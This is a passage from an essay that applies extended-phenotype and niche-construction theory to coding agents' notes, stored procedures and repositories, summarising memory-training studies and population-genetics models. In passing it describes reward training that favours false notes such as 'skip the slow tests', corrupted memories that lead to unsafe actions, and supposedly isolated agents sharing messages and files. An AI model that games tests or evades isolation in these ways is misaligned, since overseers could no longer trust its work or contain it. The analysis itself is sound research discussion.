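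Other teams are refining how to assign this credit. *Learning to Remember* (2026) gives every session that writes to memory the average success of the question sessions that follow, plus a bonus for valid tool calls. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) credits each rewrite of the memory only with the usefulness it adds over earlier versions. *Memory-R2* (2026) criticizes Memory-R1 and similar methods for not handling credit across sessions once different attempts have built up different memories. These refinements make selection on notes more precise, but the copying condition doesn't depend on them.

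### Learning from rewards and learning from a teacher

*Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments closest to the coding agent. The agents work through a shell and can keep files for the length of a task. When the model's context is nearly full, the model must write a file about the state of its work. The environment then clears the context, and the model receives only the file's location, so it has to open the file to find out where it was.

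The researchers compared two ways of training such an agent. The earlier method, CAMP-I, from *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), rewards the model for succeeding at the task. In CAMP-II, a larger model with fixed weights, the teacher, evaluates every word the smaller model produces, including its notes, and there are no task rewards. Both methods started from the same model with 4 billion weights, which succeeded on 45.3% of 640 test tasks. CAMP-I raised this to 54.2%, and CAMP-II to 64.6%.

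The better note-taker therefore fails Dawkins's test. Under CAMP-II, a style of note spreads because the teacher would have written something similar, and it would spread just as fast if every note were useless. Under CAMP-I, it spreads only if episodes that contain it go better. Whether notes are an extended phenotype depends on how the model came to write them, not on how good they are.

Luo and colleagues also tested how much the notes matter by continuing the same episode from the first clearing of the context with its own notes, with notes from another episode, and with none. Success was highest with its own notes and lowest with none. In another experiment, they left the words of the notes out of the training signal, and most of the improvement disappeared. Leaving out the same number of words at random reduced the improvement by only 1.3 percentage points. These checks concern CAMP-II,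 so they support premise 4 for CAMP-I only indirectly, by showing that notes affect later success in this kind of task. A direct test would repeat the reward training while deleting the notes before the model could use them, as in the numerical example.

MemOPD, one of the competing methods, also shows what happens without variation. It too relies on a teacher, and it makes the model rewrite its memory at every step in an unfamiliar format. Unless the model had first practised on examples, it scored zero on every type of task. It never submitted a successful answer, so the teacher had no successful behaviour to reinforce.

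### The six parts of the coding agent

The weights contain the candidate alleles, so they are not candidates for the extended phenotype. Whether the other five parts qualify varies, and sometimes depends on when the model did the work.

| Part of the agent | Do different weights make it different? | Does the difference affect which weights survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold code and system prompt, written by engineers | At most indirectly | No |
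| Shell | No | No |
| Notes written with frozen weights | Yes | No |
| Notes written during reinforcement learning, where later use earns reward | Yes | Yes |
| Procedures written by the model | Yes | As for notes, unless all variants share one library |
| Repository, in ordinary use | Yes | No |
| Repository, during reinforcement learning with tests | Yes | Yes, for whatever the tests check |

The shell is the easiest case to rule out as an extended phenotype, because it is the same program whichever model calls it. How a model uses the shell depends on its weights, but this use is ordinary behaviour, like a beaver handling a stick.

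Scaffold code is slightly harder to classify, because engineers adapt it to the model. If a model tends to forget to run the tests, they may add a reminder to the system prompt. Replacing the model could then change the scaffold through the engineers, somewhat as a worm changes how a shrimp swims. But a fair comparison between two checkpoints runs both in the same scaffold, so a difference between scaffolds can't affect which one survives. The scaffold therefore fails the copying condition, as the architect's building does. When a model writes scaffold code, or a program searches for better scaffolds automatically, the engineers are no longer the only source of variation, and the test has to be applied again.

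A note that a model writes about a database on Monday is an effect of its weights, but the weights are frozen, so they stay the same whether or not the note helps on Thursday. In principle, customers could abandon a model that takes bad notes, and the company could withdraw it, but the notes would rarely be the deciding factor. Feedback through later training data is a separate matter.

A frozen model may nevertheless have learned its note-taking through reinforcement learning. Its notes then resemble a dam built by a beaver in a zoo. The dam no longer helps to spread any allele, but the beaver builds it because its ancestors' dams did. Selection explains the style of such notes, but their content, such as that a project needs a database, comes from the project, just as the plastic chips on a bower reflect what was lying nearby. Huang and colleagues report that researchers increasingly train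 agents to manage their working memory through reinforcement learning instead of writing the rules by hand. An outsider usually can't tell whether a particular commercial agent was trained this way.

The model's library of procedures raises the same problem as a single dam shared by all beavers. If all attempts in a training group could read one library, a good procedure would raise the reward of every attempt, and the attempt that wrote it would gain no advantage over the others. Fei and colleagues prevent this by giving each of eight attempts its own copy of the memory store. They then use the highest-scoring store as the starting point for the next round, so the stores, like the weights, have a line of descent.

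The repository is perhaps the clearest example of an extended phenotype, even though nobody would call it part of the model. When developers train an agent on repairs and reward it for passing tests, the repaired code determines the reward. A tendency to write correct date functions spreads because those functions pass the tests. If the tests ignore comments, a tendency to write long comments is only a by-product, as the orange colour of a beaver's teeth may be. Outside training, as in the user's payroll program on Monday, the repair doesn't affect any model's weights.

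Reinforcement learning fits a model's notes to whatever earned reward in training, which may not be what the user wants. If the training tasks rewarded speed and never checked the slow tests, notes such as "skip the slow tests, they always fail" would have earned reward even when they were false. A user can delete such a note, but the weights still make the model likely to write another.

### Weights as DNA and context as epigenetic marks

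A different comparison treats all the weights as DNA and the text in the model's context as epigenetic marks. Epigenetic marks are chemical changes, such as the attachment of methyl groups to DNA, that affect which genes a cell uses without altering the sequence. A neuron and a liver cell carry the same DNA and differ largely because of such controls. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) proposes that system prompts and retrieved documents play the same role for a model. On this view, an agent's output depends on its weights, its "epigenetic state" and the user's query, and giving a model a guide to SQL, a database language, suppresses most of its general knowledge about poetry or history and turns it into a database specialist.

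This comparison explains well how the same weights can behave differently in different projects without retraining. It is less convincing for stored notes. Methylation controls access to genes the cell already has, whereas a note can supply something that was never in the weights, such as the fact that this project's tests need a database. A new model can also read its predecessor's notes, while a pattern of methylation has no use apart from the DNA it marks. Another of Banu's comparisons fits portable procedures better. He compares tools that an agent picks up while running to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other and that may carry new abilities.

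Neither difference refutes Banu's formal claim, which is narrower than the vocabulary suggests. He shows that a gene and an agent's capability can both be described as systems that take in signals, produce outputs and change state. He explicitly does not claim that they share a mechanism or fail in the same ways. He reports that in his experiments the biological patterns helped to organize software, but evolutionary search over agent designs did no better than random mutation.

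Banu's comparison concerns how context changes what a given model does, while Dawkins's test concerns why a tendency became common, so both can apply to the same file. A note that a model writes may express a tendency that training favoured, and when a later session reads the note, it affects how that session uses the weights. But the whole set of weights, treated as one genome, contains no competing alleles, so the DNA comparison can't by itself show that anything is an extended phenotype. Grzankowski and colleagues would also resist making replicators so central. They use the likeness between learning and selection to argue that replicators alone can't explain a complex system, since selection also depends on the larger units that interact with the world.

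### AI systems as extended phenotypes of humans

One could also call the entire agent, weights included, an extended phenotype of the people who made it. Anyone who accepts Baumard and colleagues' account of cathedrals and writing has little reason to exclude software. Human alleles help to explain why people are able to design computers and want to.

The claim fails Dawkins's test for the same reasons as the architect's building. Differences between engineers' alleles are very unlikely to explain why one agent keeps a notes file and another doesn't, and the file is just as unlikely to affect how many copies of those alleles the engineers pass on.

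## Niche construction and the dispute over it

Dawkins's test excludes a beaver dam's effects on genes that have nothing to do with building it, such as those that affect swimming, but niche construction theory starts with these effects.

The biologist Richard Lewontin argued in the early 1980s that organisms partly construct the environments to which they adapt, and John Odling-Smee named the process niche construction in 1988. In *Niche Construction* (2003), the theory's main book, Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman argue that organisms have two roles in evolution, carrying genes and altering the conditions under which selection acts on genes.

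### A deliberately wide definition

The book defines niche construction as the process by which organisms, "through their metabolism, their activities, and their choices", modify their own or each other's niches. Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Niche Construction Perspective* that this covers every change an organism makes to the world, over any length of time. It includes a warm-blooded animal heating and moistening the air next to its skin, and a carcass changing the chemistry of the soil as it rots.

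Such effects don't have to be adaptations. In the Negev desert, snails eat lichens that grow inside rock and produce soil that supports an ecosystem. Seabird droppings have turned island shrub into grassland. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) counts both as niche construction but neither as an extended phenotype. Presumably the snails eat lichen for food, and the soil is a by-product.

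The behaviour doesn't have to come from genes, either. British tits learned to open the foil tops of milk bottles, which gave them a new food. Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (1996), in an article also called *Niche Construction*, suggest that this food might now favour tits with different digestive enzymes, but say the actual consequences are unknown. Animals can also harm themselves by changing their environment, as when a population strips its own food supply. Migration counts as niche construction too, because an animal that moves meets different conditions.

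The authors chose such a wide definition because trivial-looking changes can turn out to matter. Laland and colleagues remark that a beaver's dam is more obviously important than its dung, but that the dung may well be important too. The cost is that everything an organism does becomes niche construction, since every activity changes the surroundings a little. Their 2016 article therefore gives three criteria, which it simplifies from earlier work:

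1. An organism significantly changes environmental conditions.
2. The change influences selection on some recipient population, which may belong to another species.
3. The recipient population evolves as a result.

According to the article, the first two are sufficient for niche construction, and the third shows that evolution has followed from it. This definition is narrower than the 2003 one, which Scott-Phillips and colleagues read as including changes with no evolutionary consequences. The article also leaves researchers to judge what is "significant", and it acknowledges that for many nests and burrows nobody has yet demonstrated evolutionary feedback. It seems simplest to keep the wide definition and treat selection and evolution as further questions about each case.

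### Ecological inheritance

The 1996 article introduces ecological inheritance by comparing spiders, cuckoos and earthworms. A spider builds a web because it has inherited genes for building one. Since every generation has lived with webs, webs can favour further traits. For example, spiders of the genus *Cyclosa* put dummy spiders in their webs to distract birds. But each spider spins its own web and does not leave it to its young.

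A cuckoo chick receives something from outside its body: the host bird's nest, which its mother chose. Life in that nest has apparently favoured chicks that hatch early and push out the host's eggs. Earthworms change their environment for longer. They drag leaves into the soil, mix them with minerals and digest the result, so each generation lives in soil that many earlier generations have processed. That soil may favour worms with a different skin or more mucus.

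In ecological inheritance, ancestors leave their descendants altered conditions of this kind, which change the selection acting on the descendants. The cuckoo's nest and the earthworms' soil qualify, but the spider's web doesn't. Beaver dams also qualify, because families often maintain them for decades. *What's new about niche construction theory?*, a page on a website run by the theory's advocates, points out that descendants experience the altered selection for as long as the dam and lake remain.

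"Inheritance" has a loose meaning here. Parents pass on copies of their genes, whereas a pond lasts on its own or because beavers keep repairing it. A beaver that moves in from another valley inherits the pond as fully as the builders' own young do, so ecological inheritance doesn't have to follow lines of descent.

### Two genes and a resource

*The evolutionary consequences of niche construction* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 1996) models this feedback mathematically with two genes. The first gene affects how much the population adds to a resource, such as fertile soil. The amount of the resource then determines selection on the second gene, which might, for example, affect an earthworm's skin. *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 1999) extends the model so that outside causes can also renew or deplete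 the resource.

They later made a version for learned behaviour. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2001), in *Cultural niche construction and human evolution*, give the following equation for the resource R, which lies between 0 and 1:

R(t) = λ₁R(t−1)(1 − γp(t)) + λ₂p(t) + λ₃

Here t is the generation and p is the frequency of constructors, the individuals that alter the resource. λ₁ is the share of the resource that would survive from the previous generation if constructors did not alter it, λ₂ is what constructors add, γ is what they use up, and λ₃ is supply from elsewhere. For simplicity, constructors either add to the resource or deplete it, so either λ₂ or γ is always zero. A simpler version omits outside causes and sets R to the average of p over the last n generations.

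The second gene has two alleles, A and a, and each animal carries two copies. Its fitness, meaning its expected success in surviving and breeding, has a fixed part and a part that depends on the resource:

| Genotype | Part of fitness that depends on the resource |
|---|---|
| AA | εR |
| Aa | ε√(R(1 − R)) |
| aa | ε(1 − R) |

The number ε sets how strongly the resource matters. Suppose ε is positive and the fixed parts are all equal. When R is 0.8, the three values are 0.8ε, 0.4ε and 0.2ε, so selection favours allele A. When R is 0.2, the order reverses, and when R is 0.5, all three are equal, so A gains on its rival only when R exceeds 0.5.

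Now suppose that nine-tenths of the resource survives each generation, constructors can add up to a tenth, and nothing else affects it. The equation becomes:

R(t) = 0.9R(t−1) + 0.1p(t)

Before generation 1 there are no constructors and no resource. Then a new behaviour spreads so fast that p jumps from 0 to 1. After t generations R is 1 − 0.9^t, which approaches 1 as t grows. If all the constructors vanish once R is close to 1, R falls as 0.9^t, with t now counted from their disappearance.

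| Generations since the change | R after constructors appear | R after constructors vanish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The behaviour changes completely in one generation, but R doesn't pass 0.5 until generation 7. During this six-generation lag, selection on the second gene still acts against A. The frequency of A takes even longer to recover. If ε is 0.1 and the fixed fitness is 1, a rare A allele becomes about 14% rarer in the first six generations and only regains its starting frequency in generation 17. In a small population it might disappear before the soil suits it. The 1996 article *Niche Construction* mentions the danger that a population may lose the genetic variation it needs before selection starts to favour that variation.

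The right-hand column shows momentum. After the last constructor is gone, R stays above 0.5 for six more generations, so A keeps spreading in an environment that no living animal is maintaining. Anyone who looked only at current behaviour would expect selection to have reversed already.

The lag and the momentum last longer when the resource is more durable. If only half of it survived each generation and constructors could replace the other half, R would pass 0.5 in generation 2. If 99% survived and constructors added 1%, R would not pass 0.5 until generation 69.

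The 1996 model has other results that would be surprising if selection came from a fixed environment. For example, an otherwise harmful allele can take over a population. Suppose the fixed parts of fitness are 0.99 for AA, 1 for Aa and 1.01 for aa, so A is slightly harmful. With R at 0.8 and ε at 0.1, the total fitnesses become 1.07, 1.04 and 1.03, so A spreads. Niche construction can also keep two alleles in a population where one would normally replace the other, or remove one where both would normally persist.

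In the 2001 version, children learn the niche-constructing behaviour from their parents. If only one parent is a constructor and the child is equally likely to take after either, the results resemble those for genetic inheritance. If such children prefer one of the two behaviours, niche construction can have a much smaller or much larger effect, depending on the preference.

Laland and colleagues (2001) use the example of yam farmers in West Africa to explain why R needs its own equation. The farmers cut clearings in the rainforest, which leaves more standing water where malaria mosquitoes breed. Malaria favours the sickle-cell allele, because one copy gives some protection. The number of farmers doesn't predict the allele's frequency well, because the mosquitoes depend on the amount of water, which depends partly on rain.

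### Built environments and heritability

Many traits, such as body size, vary by degree and depend on a large number of genes. Breeders predict how such a trait will respond to selection from its heritability, the share of the variation between individuals that comes from genetic differences. If the heritability of height is 0.5 and the chosen parents average 2 cm taller than their population, their offspring should average about 1 cm taller than that population.

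Fogarty and Wade (2022), in *Niche construction in quantitative traits*, ask what happens to this calculation when animals build part of the environment in which the trait develops. They consider two traits. Trait 2 produces a resource, and the resource affects trait 1, which could be body size. An individual's value for trait 1 is:

z₁(t) = a₁(t) + e₁(t) + Ψ Σᵢ Σ_τ μ^τ z₂,ᵢ(t−τ)

The first two terms are the usual contributions of the individual's own genes (a₁) and chance effects of the surroundings (e₁). The third adds up the building done by all N members of a group in the present generation and the previous n generations. Ψ is the strength of the resource's effect, and μ is the share of past work that survives each generation. With μ at 0.85, what a group built five generations ago retains about 44% of its original value.

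This can make a trait respond to selection much faster. One example is a group of five with an average relatedness of 0.1 and the genetic variances that Fogarty and Wade use to compare responses, where selection acts only on body size. If the resource has no effect (Ψ = 0), their formula gives an increase of 2.0 units in a generation. If Ψ is 0.2 and the resource preserves the work of two earlier generations, the increase is 3.7 units, and with twenty earlier generations it is 4.2. A resource that reduces body size slows the response, to 0.6 units when Ψ is −0.2 and the resource preserves the work of twenty earlier generations.

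Past generations affect the increase only if group members are related, because the formula multiplies every term for those generations by the average relatedness within the group. If the members are unrelated, the increase is 3.3 units however long the resource lasts. Shared ponds raised the same problem for the high-dam allele, which could spread only because beavers live behind their relatives' dams. A resource can still alter selection on everyone who uses it, related or not, but this model leaves that effect out. It also assumes constant genetic variances, which is reasonable only over short periods and with weak selection.

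Heritability itself becomes harder to define. Normally one can calculate it from the variance of an individual's own genetic contribution, from the variance of its breeding value (the total average effect of its genes, on others as well as itself), or from the genetic part of the variance in the trait. All three give the same answer. Fogarty and Wade first show how they come apart when one unrelated partner affects another directly, without a lasting resource. Let G₁₁ and G₂₂ be the genetic variances of the two traits, G₁₂ their genetic covariance, and E₁₁ and E₂₂ the variances due to chance. The variance of trait 1 is then:

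V = G₁₁ + E₁₁ + Ψ²(G₂₂ + E₂₂)

and the three heritabilities are:

- G₁₁ / V
- (G₁₁ + 2ΨG₁₂ + Ψ²G₂₂) / V
- (G₁₁ + Ψ²G₂₂) / V

Suppose G₁₁ is 2, G₁₂ and G₂₂ are 0.9, E₁₁ is 0.5, E₂₂ is 1 and Ψ is 0.5. The results are 0.67, 1.05 and 0.75. The second number can't be a share of the variation, because it exceeds 1. It indicates that the population can respond to selection faster than the differences between individuals would suggest, because some of the heritable influence on each animal comes from its companions.

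When the influence lies in a lasting structure, comparing parents with offspring isn't reliable either, because some of the difference between them comes from the structure having grown or decayed in the meantime. Fogarty and Wade argue that breeders and conservationists could misjudge a species if they measured only its genes. In crossbred chickens, the effect of companions may account for up to 87% of the heritable variation in survival. Fogarty and Wade also cite experiments on dung beetles in which building by mothers and larvae influenced the offspring's traits and the heritability of those traits. But they acknowledge that researchers have rarely measured the effects of built environments, so nobody knows how often these effects are large.

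### Building and merely changing

In the 2004 reply where he excluded the architect's building from the extended phenotype, Dawkins also wrote that the phrase "niche construction" "should be abandoned forthwith". Following the philosopher Kim Sterelny, he separated niche construction proper, in which organisms engineer their surroundings, from "niche changing", in which the surroundings change as a by-product of how organisms live. Beavers with certain alleles may do better because their dams make ponds, so the pond could explain why they build. The bacteria that filled the atmosphere with oxygen did so only as a by-product of photosynthesis. Dawkins thought that using one name for both processes encouraged people to confuse them.

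Fogarty and Wade reply that the difference is one of degree. In their view, some alterations affect only how a trait develops, some also affect selection, and some affect heritability as well. Any of these can influence evolution, whether or not the organism "engineered" it. They take Dawkins to claim that by-products matter less in evolution, and their model is a good answer to that claim because its equation for R gives the same lag whether earthworms process soil for their own advantage or just in the course of eating.

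But the model doesn't remove Dawkins's distinction. An alteration can greatly affect later evolution without those effects explaining why the organism makes it. The oxygen in the air had enormous consequences, but they don't explain why the first photosynthetic bacteria photosynthesized. The distinction is indispensable for understanding what a structure is for, but less useful for predicting how the structure will affect its inhabitants.

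One theoretical result doesn't fit neatly into either of his two categories. Laland and colleagues (2016) describe models in which an allele spreads because of an environmental by-product. Suppose an allele makes plants drop more litter, and the litter favours a different allele for fire resistance. If plants that drop more litter tend to grow in the places they have altered, both alleles will often end up in the same plants. As fire resistance spreads, the litter allele spreads with it, even if dropping litter slightly reduces a plant's fitness. The litter affects how many copies the litter allele leaves, so it meets the copying condition. But Laland and colleagues don't consider it an adaptation, because selection favours the fire resistance and the litter allele benefits only from the association. By Dawkins's stricter standard, the litter would probably not be an extended phenotype.

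### An advocate and four sceptics

Much of the hostility to the theory has been a reaction to the claims made for it. *Niche Markets* (Manning and Godfray, 2004), a review of the 2003 book, calls it a work of advocacy and quotes its claim that niche construction "requires a reformulation of evolutionary theory". Another reviewer, Edmund Brodie, said the book attacked a straw man. In a passage that *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* (2017) reproduces, he objects to the book's suggestion that biologists treat selection as something living things can't alter, and points out that the book itself lists many established ideas to the contrary, such as the coevolution of species.

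*The Niche Construction Perspective* is the most useful account of the dispute because both sides wrote it. Four sceptics, Thomas Scott-Phillips, David Shuker, Thomas Dickins and Stuart West, drafted a critical paper and sent it to Kevin Laland for comments. The five then rewrote it together and set out where they disagreed.

Proponents and critics of niche construction theory agree that organisms alter selection, that biologists studied this long before the theory had a name, and that standard evolutionary theory has the means to study it. Laland also concedes that standard theory could in principle make all the same predictions. They disagree about whether niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right or only one of the causes of selection.

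Their main example is the ability of some adults to digest lactose, the sugar in milk. All human babies can do this, but many people lose the ability as they grow up. The alleles that preserve it are more common in populations with a history of dairy farming.

The sceptics regard dairy farming as a cause of natural selection, not as an evolutionary process in its own right. They recognize four evolutionary processes, all of which change allele frequencies directly: natural selection, mutation, migration and genetic drift (chance fluctuations in those frequencies). Dairy farming affected the frequencies only indirectly, by changing what people ate. Adults who could digest milk then had more surviving children than adults who couldn't, so the alleles that let them digest it became more common. A change of climate might have favoured some other allele in the same way, and the sceptics note that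 nobody lists climate change as an evolutionary process.

Laland thinks this account describes the events correctly but treats their main cause as background. He gives three reasons why dairy farming differs from a change of climate. First, people kept cattle because they knew what cattle were good for, so the change in the environment wasn't random. Second, the supply of milk depended on how many people farmed, over many generations, whereas the weather doesn't depend in this way on the organisms that adapt to it. Third, dairy farming didn't spread through the success of alleles for it. The practice came first and created selection on alleles that hadn't caused it.

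He also points out that biologists who worked with the standard account had long favoured the idea that the alleles spread before dairy farming, and that researchers sympathetic to his view showed that farming came first. The sceptics reply that one mistaken hypothesis doesn't count against the standard account, since that account explains the corrected facts equally well.

The five authors acknowledge that this disagreement is partly about what "evolutionary process" means. The sceptics are right if the term covers only what changes gene frequencies directly. In the two-gene model, R alters the fitness of the genotypes, and selection then changes the frequency of A. Niche construction does qualify under Laland's preferred definition, which includes anything that systematically influences the direction or speed of evolution.

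Laland's comparison with the weather is stronger than his argument about the list of processes. To predict selection from a changing climate, one needs a record or forecast of the climate. To predict selection from dairy farming, one also needs to know how many people farm, what influences that number and how quickly the milk supply responds. The two-gene model therefore includes p in its equation for R. The sceptics don't deny this, and note that biologists already model similar feedback in other contexts. But one can accept their definition of an evolutionary process and still think that the feedback needs its own equation.

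They also disagree about whether niche construction generally makes environments suit the organisms that alter them. Laland argues that it usually does, at least in the short term, because an organism that changed its surroundings at random wouldn't survive for long. The sceptics answer that niche construction includes both helpful and harmful changes and, unlike selection, has no mechanism for keeping the helpful ones and removing the rest. Parasites, for example, may compete to extract so much from their host that it dies early. The sceptics have the better case if the definition is as wide as intended. Laland's claim is more plausible for nests and dams, but natural selection probably explains much of why those tend to be useful.

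### One dam, two theories

The dam is a phenotype of the invented high-dam allele, just as hard teeth are a phenotype. The deep pond may also favour beavers with broader tails because they swim better. For a broad-tail allele, the dam is part of the environment, because it affects how well the allele does but the allele doesn't account for any difference in the dam.

The boundary between extended phenotype and environment therefore depends on which alleles one is asking about. The same part of a dam can be extended phenotype for one allele and environment for another. The boundary can vary even for a single allele. When a young beaver takes over a pond that strangers built fifty years ago, the old dam is part of its environment, but whatever the beaver adds because it carries the high-dam allele may belong to that allele's extended phenotype.

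In the two-gene model, R is always part of the second gene's environment. In the basic model, R is not an extended phenotype of the first gene, even though that gene produces it. The whole population shares one resource, and constructors get no more of it than anyone else, so R gives the constructing allele no direct advantage. The allele could benefit only indirectly, by occurring together with A more often than expected by chance. The model isolates the kind of feedback that Dawkins's test leaves out. To make R an extended phenotype as well, one would have to divide the population into families, each with its own resource, such as a pond.

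*The extended phenotype(s)* (Wells, 2015) argues that treating a structure such as a beaver's dam as part of the environment is better than grouping it with the beaver's genes, because it explains more. A dam affects its builders' evolution in many ways, but the extended phenotype covers only the feedback to the genes responsible for building. Niche construction can cover all these effects, including those on swimming, social behaviour and disease.

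The premise is true, but it also applies to bodies. Harder front teeth let a beaver fell larger trees, which may favour stronger jaw muscles and a different digestion. These traits depend on genes other than the ones that harden the teeth. Flamingos are a real example. They get their pink colour from the crustaceans they eat, so genes that influence their diet affect what their pigment-handling genes can do. The 1996 article *Niche Construction* compares such interactions to epistasis, in which one gene's effect depends on another. If affecting selection on many other genes were enough to make something environment instead of phenotype, the beaver's teeth would be part of its environment too.

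Wells's argument shows that describing the dam only as an extended phenotype leaves out most of its evolutionary consequences, but it doesn't show that the term is wrong. An allele for building higher dams would still spread because of what the dam does for its carriers, however many other genes the pond also affects.

Durability is a better reason for treating dams differently from teeth. A beaver's teeth stop working when the beaver dies, so they can't go on favouring strong jaws in a population whose teeth have become soft. A dam can outlast its builder, and beavers that carry none of the builder's alleles may live behind it. Selection on those beavers can therefore lag behind changes in the living population's behaviour, or continue after building has stopped.

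## How AI models change the environments that shape them

A coding agent's notes can outlast the model that wrote them, much as a dam can outlast the beavers that built it. But niche construction matters to evolutionary theory mainly because it changes selection, and a note can change what an agent does without changing which model weights are kept.

### Later sessions and later models

Over hours or days, a model changes its notes, its library of procedures and the repository it works in. These persist as files and affect how the model behaves in later sessions, while its weights stay the same.

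Over months or years, models change the public supply of text and code, and some of the tasks and scaffolds that developers use. These changes persist in training data and training environments. Training then rewards somewhat different behaviour, which changes the weights of later models.

Both processes are niche construction by the wide definition of 2003. The narrower criteria that Laland, Matthews and Feldman gave in 2016 require the altered environment to influence selection on some population. In general, only the slower process does this. The faster one is more like a change in the conditions in which an organism develops. A seedling grows taller in rich soil than one with the same genes in poor soil, but this difference doesn't mean that the soil favours one allele over another.

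A note from the faster process can also affect the slower one. If the company trains its next model on records of the payroll agent's Thursday session, Monday's note about the database may influence the new weights. Notes already influence weights when they affect the reward in reinforcement learning.

### How files change an unchanged model

Zhou and colleagues use an idea from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman to explain why such files can have large effects. With a shopping list, the shopper only has to recognize what to buy, which is easier than recalling it. The list changes the task without enlarging the shopper's memory. Similarly, a model with a memory store can look up a project's test command instead of working it out again. A stored procedure lets the model combine steps that have worked before, so its behavior varies less between attempts. With fixed formats for calling tools,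 the model doesn't have to guess how to phrase a request.

In one example, an agent has to add a feature to a large repository, run the tests and submit the change for review. Stored help makes this task easier for the same model, which would otherwise have to keep the project's structure, conventions and the state of the work in its prompt.

These aids also affect one another. When the model follows a procedure, the resulting record may enter the memory store, and what the model later finds there can influence which procedure it chooses. Good ideas and mistakes can therefore both persist across many sessions.

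### Procedures written by people and by models

The largest controlled comparison, *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without procedures that people had selected. Contributors took the procedures from public repositories or their own experience, and the team rejected any that gave away a task's answer. Automatic tests graded the results. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, the procedures raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Each combination used the same weights in both conditions, so the improvement came from the procedures.

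With three of the combinations, the agent also had to write its own procedures and then solve the task using only those. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with having no procedures.

| Agent | Procedures selected by people | Procedures written by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

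Li and colleagues found three causes: agents sometimes never opened the procedures they had written, writing them took effort away from the task, and some procedures contained mistakes stated confidently. But these agents wrote their procedures before attempting the task, so they had no successes or failures to learn from. The result is good evidence that a model gains little by writing down what it already believes, but much weaker evidence about procedures based on experience, such as the payroll agent's account of how it found the date error.

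Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, tested procedures that an agent had revised after seeing them used. The agent uses records of attempts to work out why they failed, then writes and tests one or two new versions. A separate reviewer, which can't see the first agent's reasoning, rejects versions that make no real difference or that the agent attempting the task never opens. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna throughout, agents succeeded 60.7% of the time with the revised procedures and 56.4% with procedures selected by people. SkillEvolver, an earlier method in which an agent follows fixed instructions to write a procedure and revise it over two rounds, reached 54.5%.

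The comparison probably favours the revised procedures, because the agent tuned each one to a particular task, whereas the human contributors wrote theirs for a whole class of problems. The agent had also improved its own instructions for revising, and without that step the figure was 55.9%, about the same as for the procedures people selected. Still, the result suggests that a model with feedback from tests can write procedures about as useful as those people select. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) describes another positive case, in which a memory of procedures drawn from an agent's own experience corrected 17 errors that the agent made without it and introduced only two new ones.

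The benefit is less clear for the instruction files that many software projects now keep for coding agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 established programming tasks and 138 new ones from 12 lesser-known projects. Compared with having no file, files written by models lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the established tasks and 2% on the new ones. Files written by the projects' developers, which existed only for the new tasks, raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the models' files. The agents generally followed the instructions, so they tested and explored more, and model-written files increased costs by at least 20%.

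*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no benefit, using two leading agents. It explains that the agents failed because they couldn't write the required code, and knowing more about the repository didn't help with that. This fits the SkillsBench results, where procedures added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, which models' training already covers well. An inherited file seems to help most when it supplies something the weights lack.

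An agent also has to find the file, and it can easily overlook a useful procedure in a way that a beaver can't overlook the pond it lives in. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that the gains from good procedures shrank substantially when agents had to decide for themselves what to load and pick out useful procedures from distracting ones.

### Errors that survive deletion

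Stored errors can do more harm than having no memory at all. *StateWise* (2026) reports that agents completed far fewer tasks and took more unsafe actions when a single memory record was corrupted and everything else stayed the same. Deleting the record made the agents safer but did little to restore task completion, because the tasks depended on the correct version of the information. If the payroll agent's notes include an instruction to skip the slow tests, deleting it may not be enough, because the agent also needs to know that the tests require a database.

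Errors can also spread through records of past work. An agent retrieves a flawed record as an example, imitates it and stores the result, which may mislead a later session. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) calls this error propagation. In the paper's experiment, a driving agent's performance fell rapidly within 500 runs after researchers added errors to its initial memory, even though the memory stayed fixed.

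Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a less direct route. Suppose a model infers a wrong rule from its experience and acts on it in a later session. The model may then infer the same rule again from the record of that session. Deleting the original rule doesn't remove the error, because the record remains. The two-gene model has a similar momentum, since a resource goes on affecting a population after the last constructor has gone. Wang and colleagues found that earlier rules were associated with later ones, which is consistent with this process but doesn't establish that one caused the other.

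They also compared several kinds of memory with three models in three simulated settings (household tasks, online shopping and school science). Memory helped in most cases, but the same method could help one model and harm another. ExpeL, which stores lessons from experience, raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success on household tasks from 70.4% to 88.0% but lowered Llama-4-Scout's from 29.3% to 7.2%.

Storing only records of what happened worked better than storing only the rules inferred from them in seven of the nine combinations of model and setting. Wang and colleagues therefore propose keeping the records, writing new advice for each task and discarding the advice afterwards. This method did better than every alternative in seven of the nine combinations. It doesn't eliminate the feedback, because the temporary advice still influences the records that later sessions use.

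In at least one case, agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other shared messages and files. When agents can act on what other agents have written, treating one agent and its own notes as the whole system leaves out part of what determines that agent's behaviour.

### A world partly of the models' own making

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, offers the most explicit theory of how model output could affect later training. The paper asks which facts about the world a language model has to track in order to predict text. For a given set of internal distinctions, the lowest average prediction error that a model can achieve has two parts:

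lowest error = unavoidable uncertainty + cost of missing distinctions

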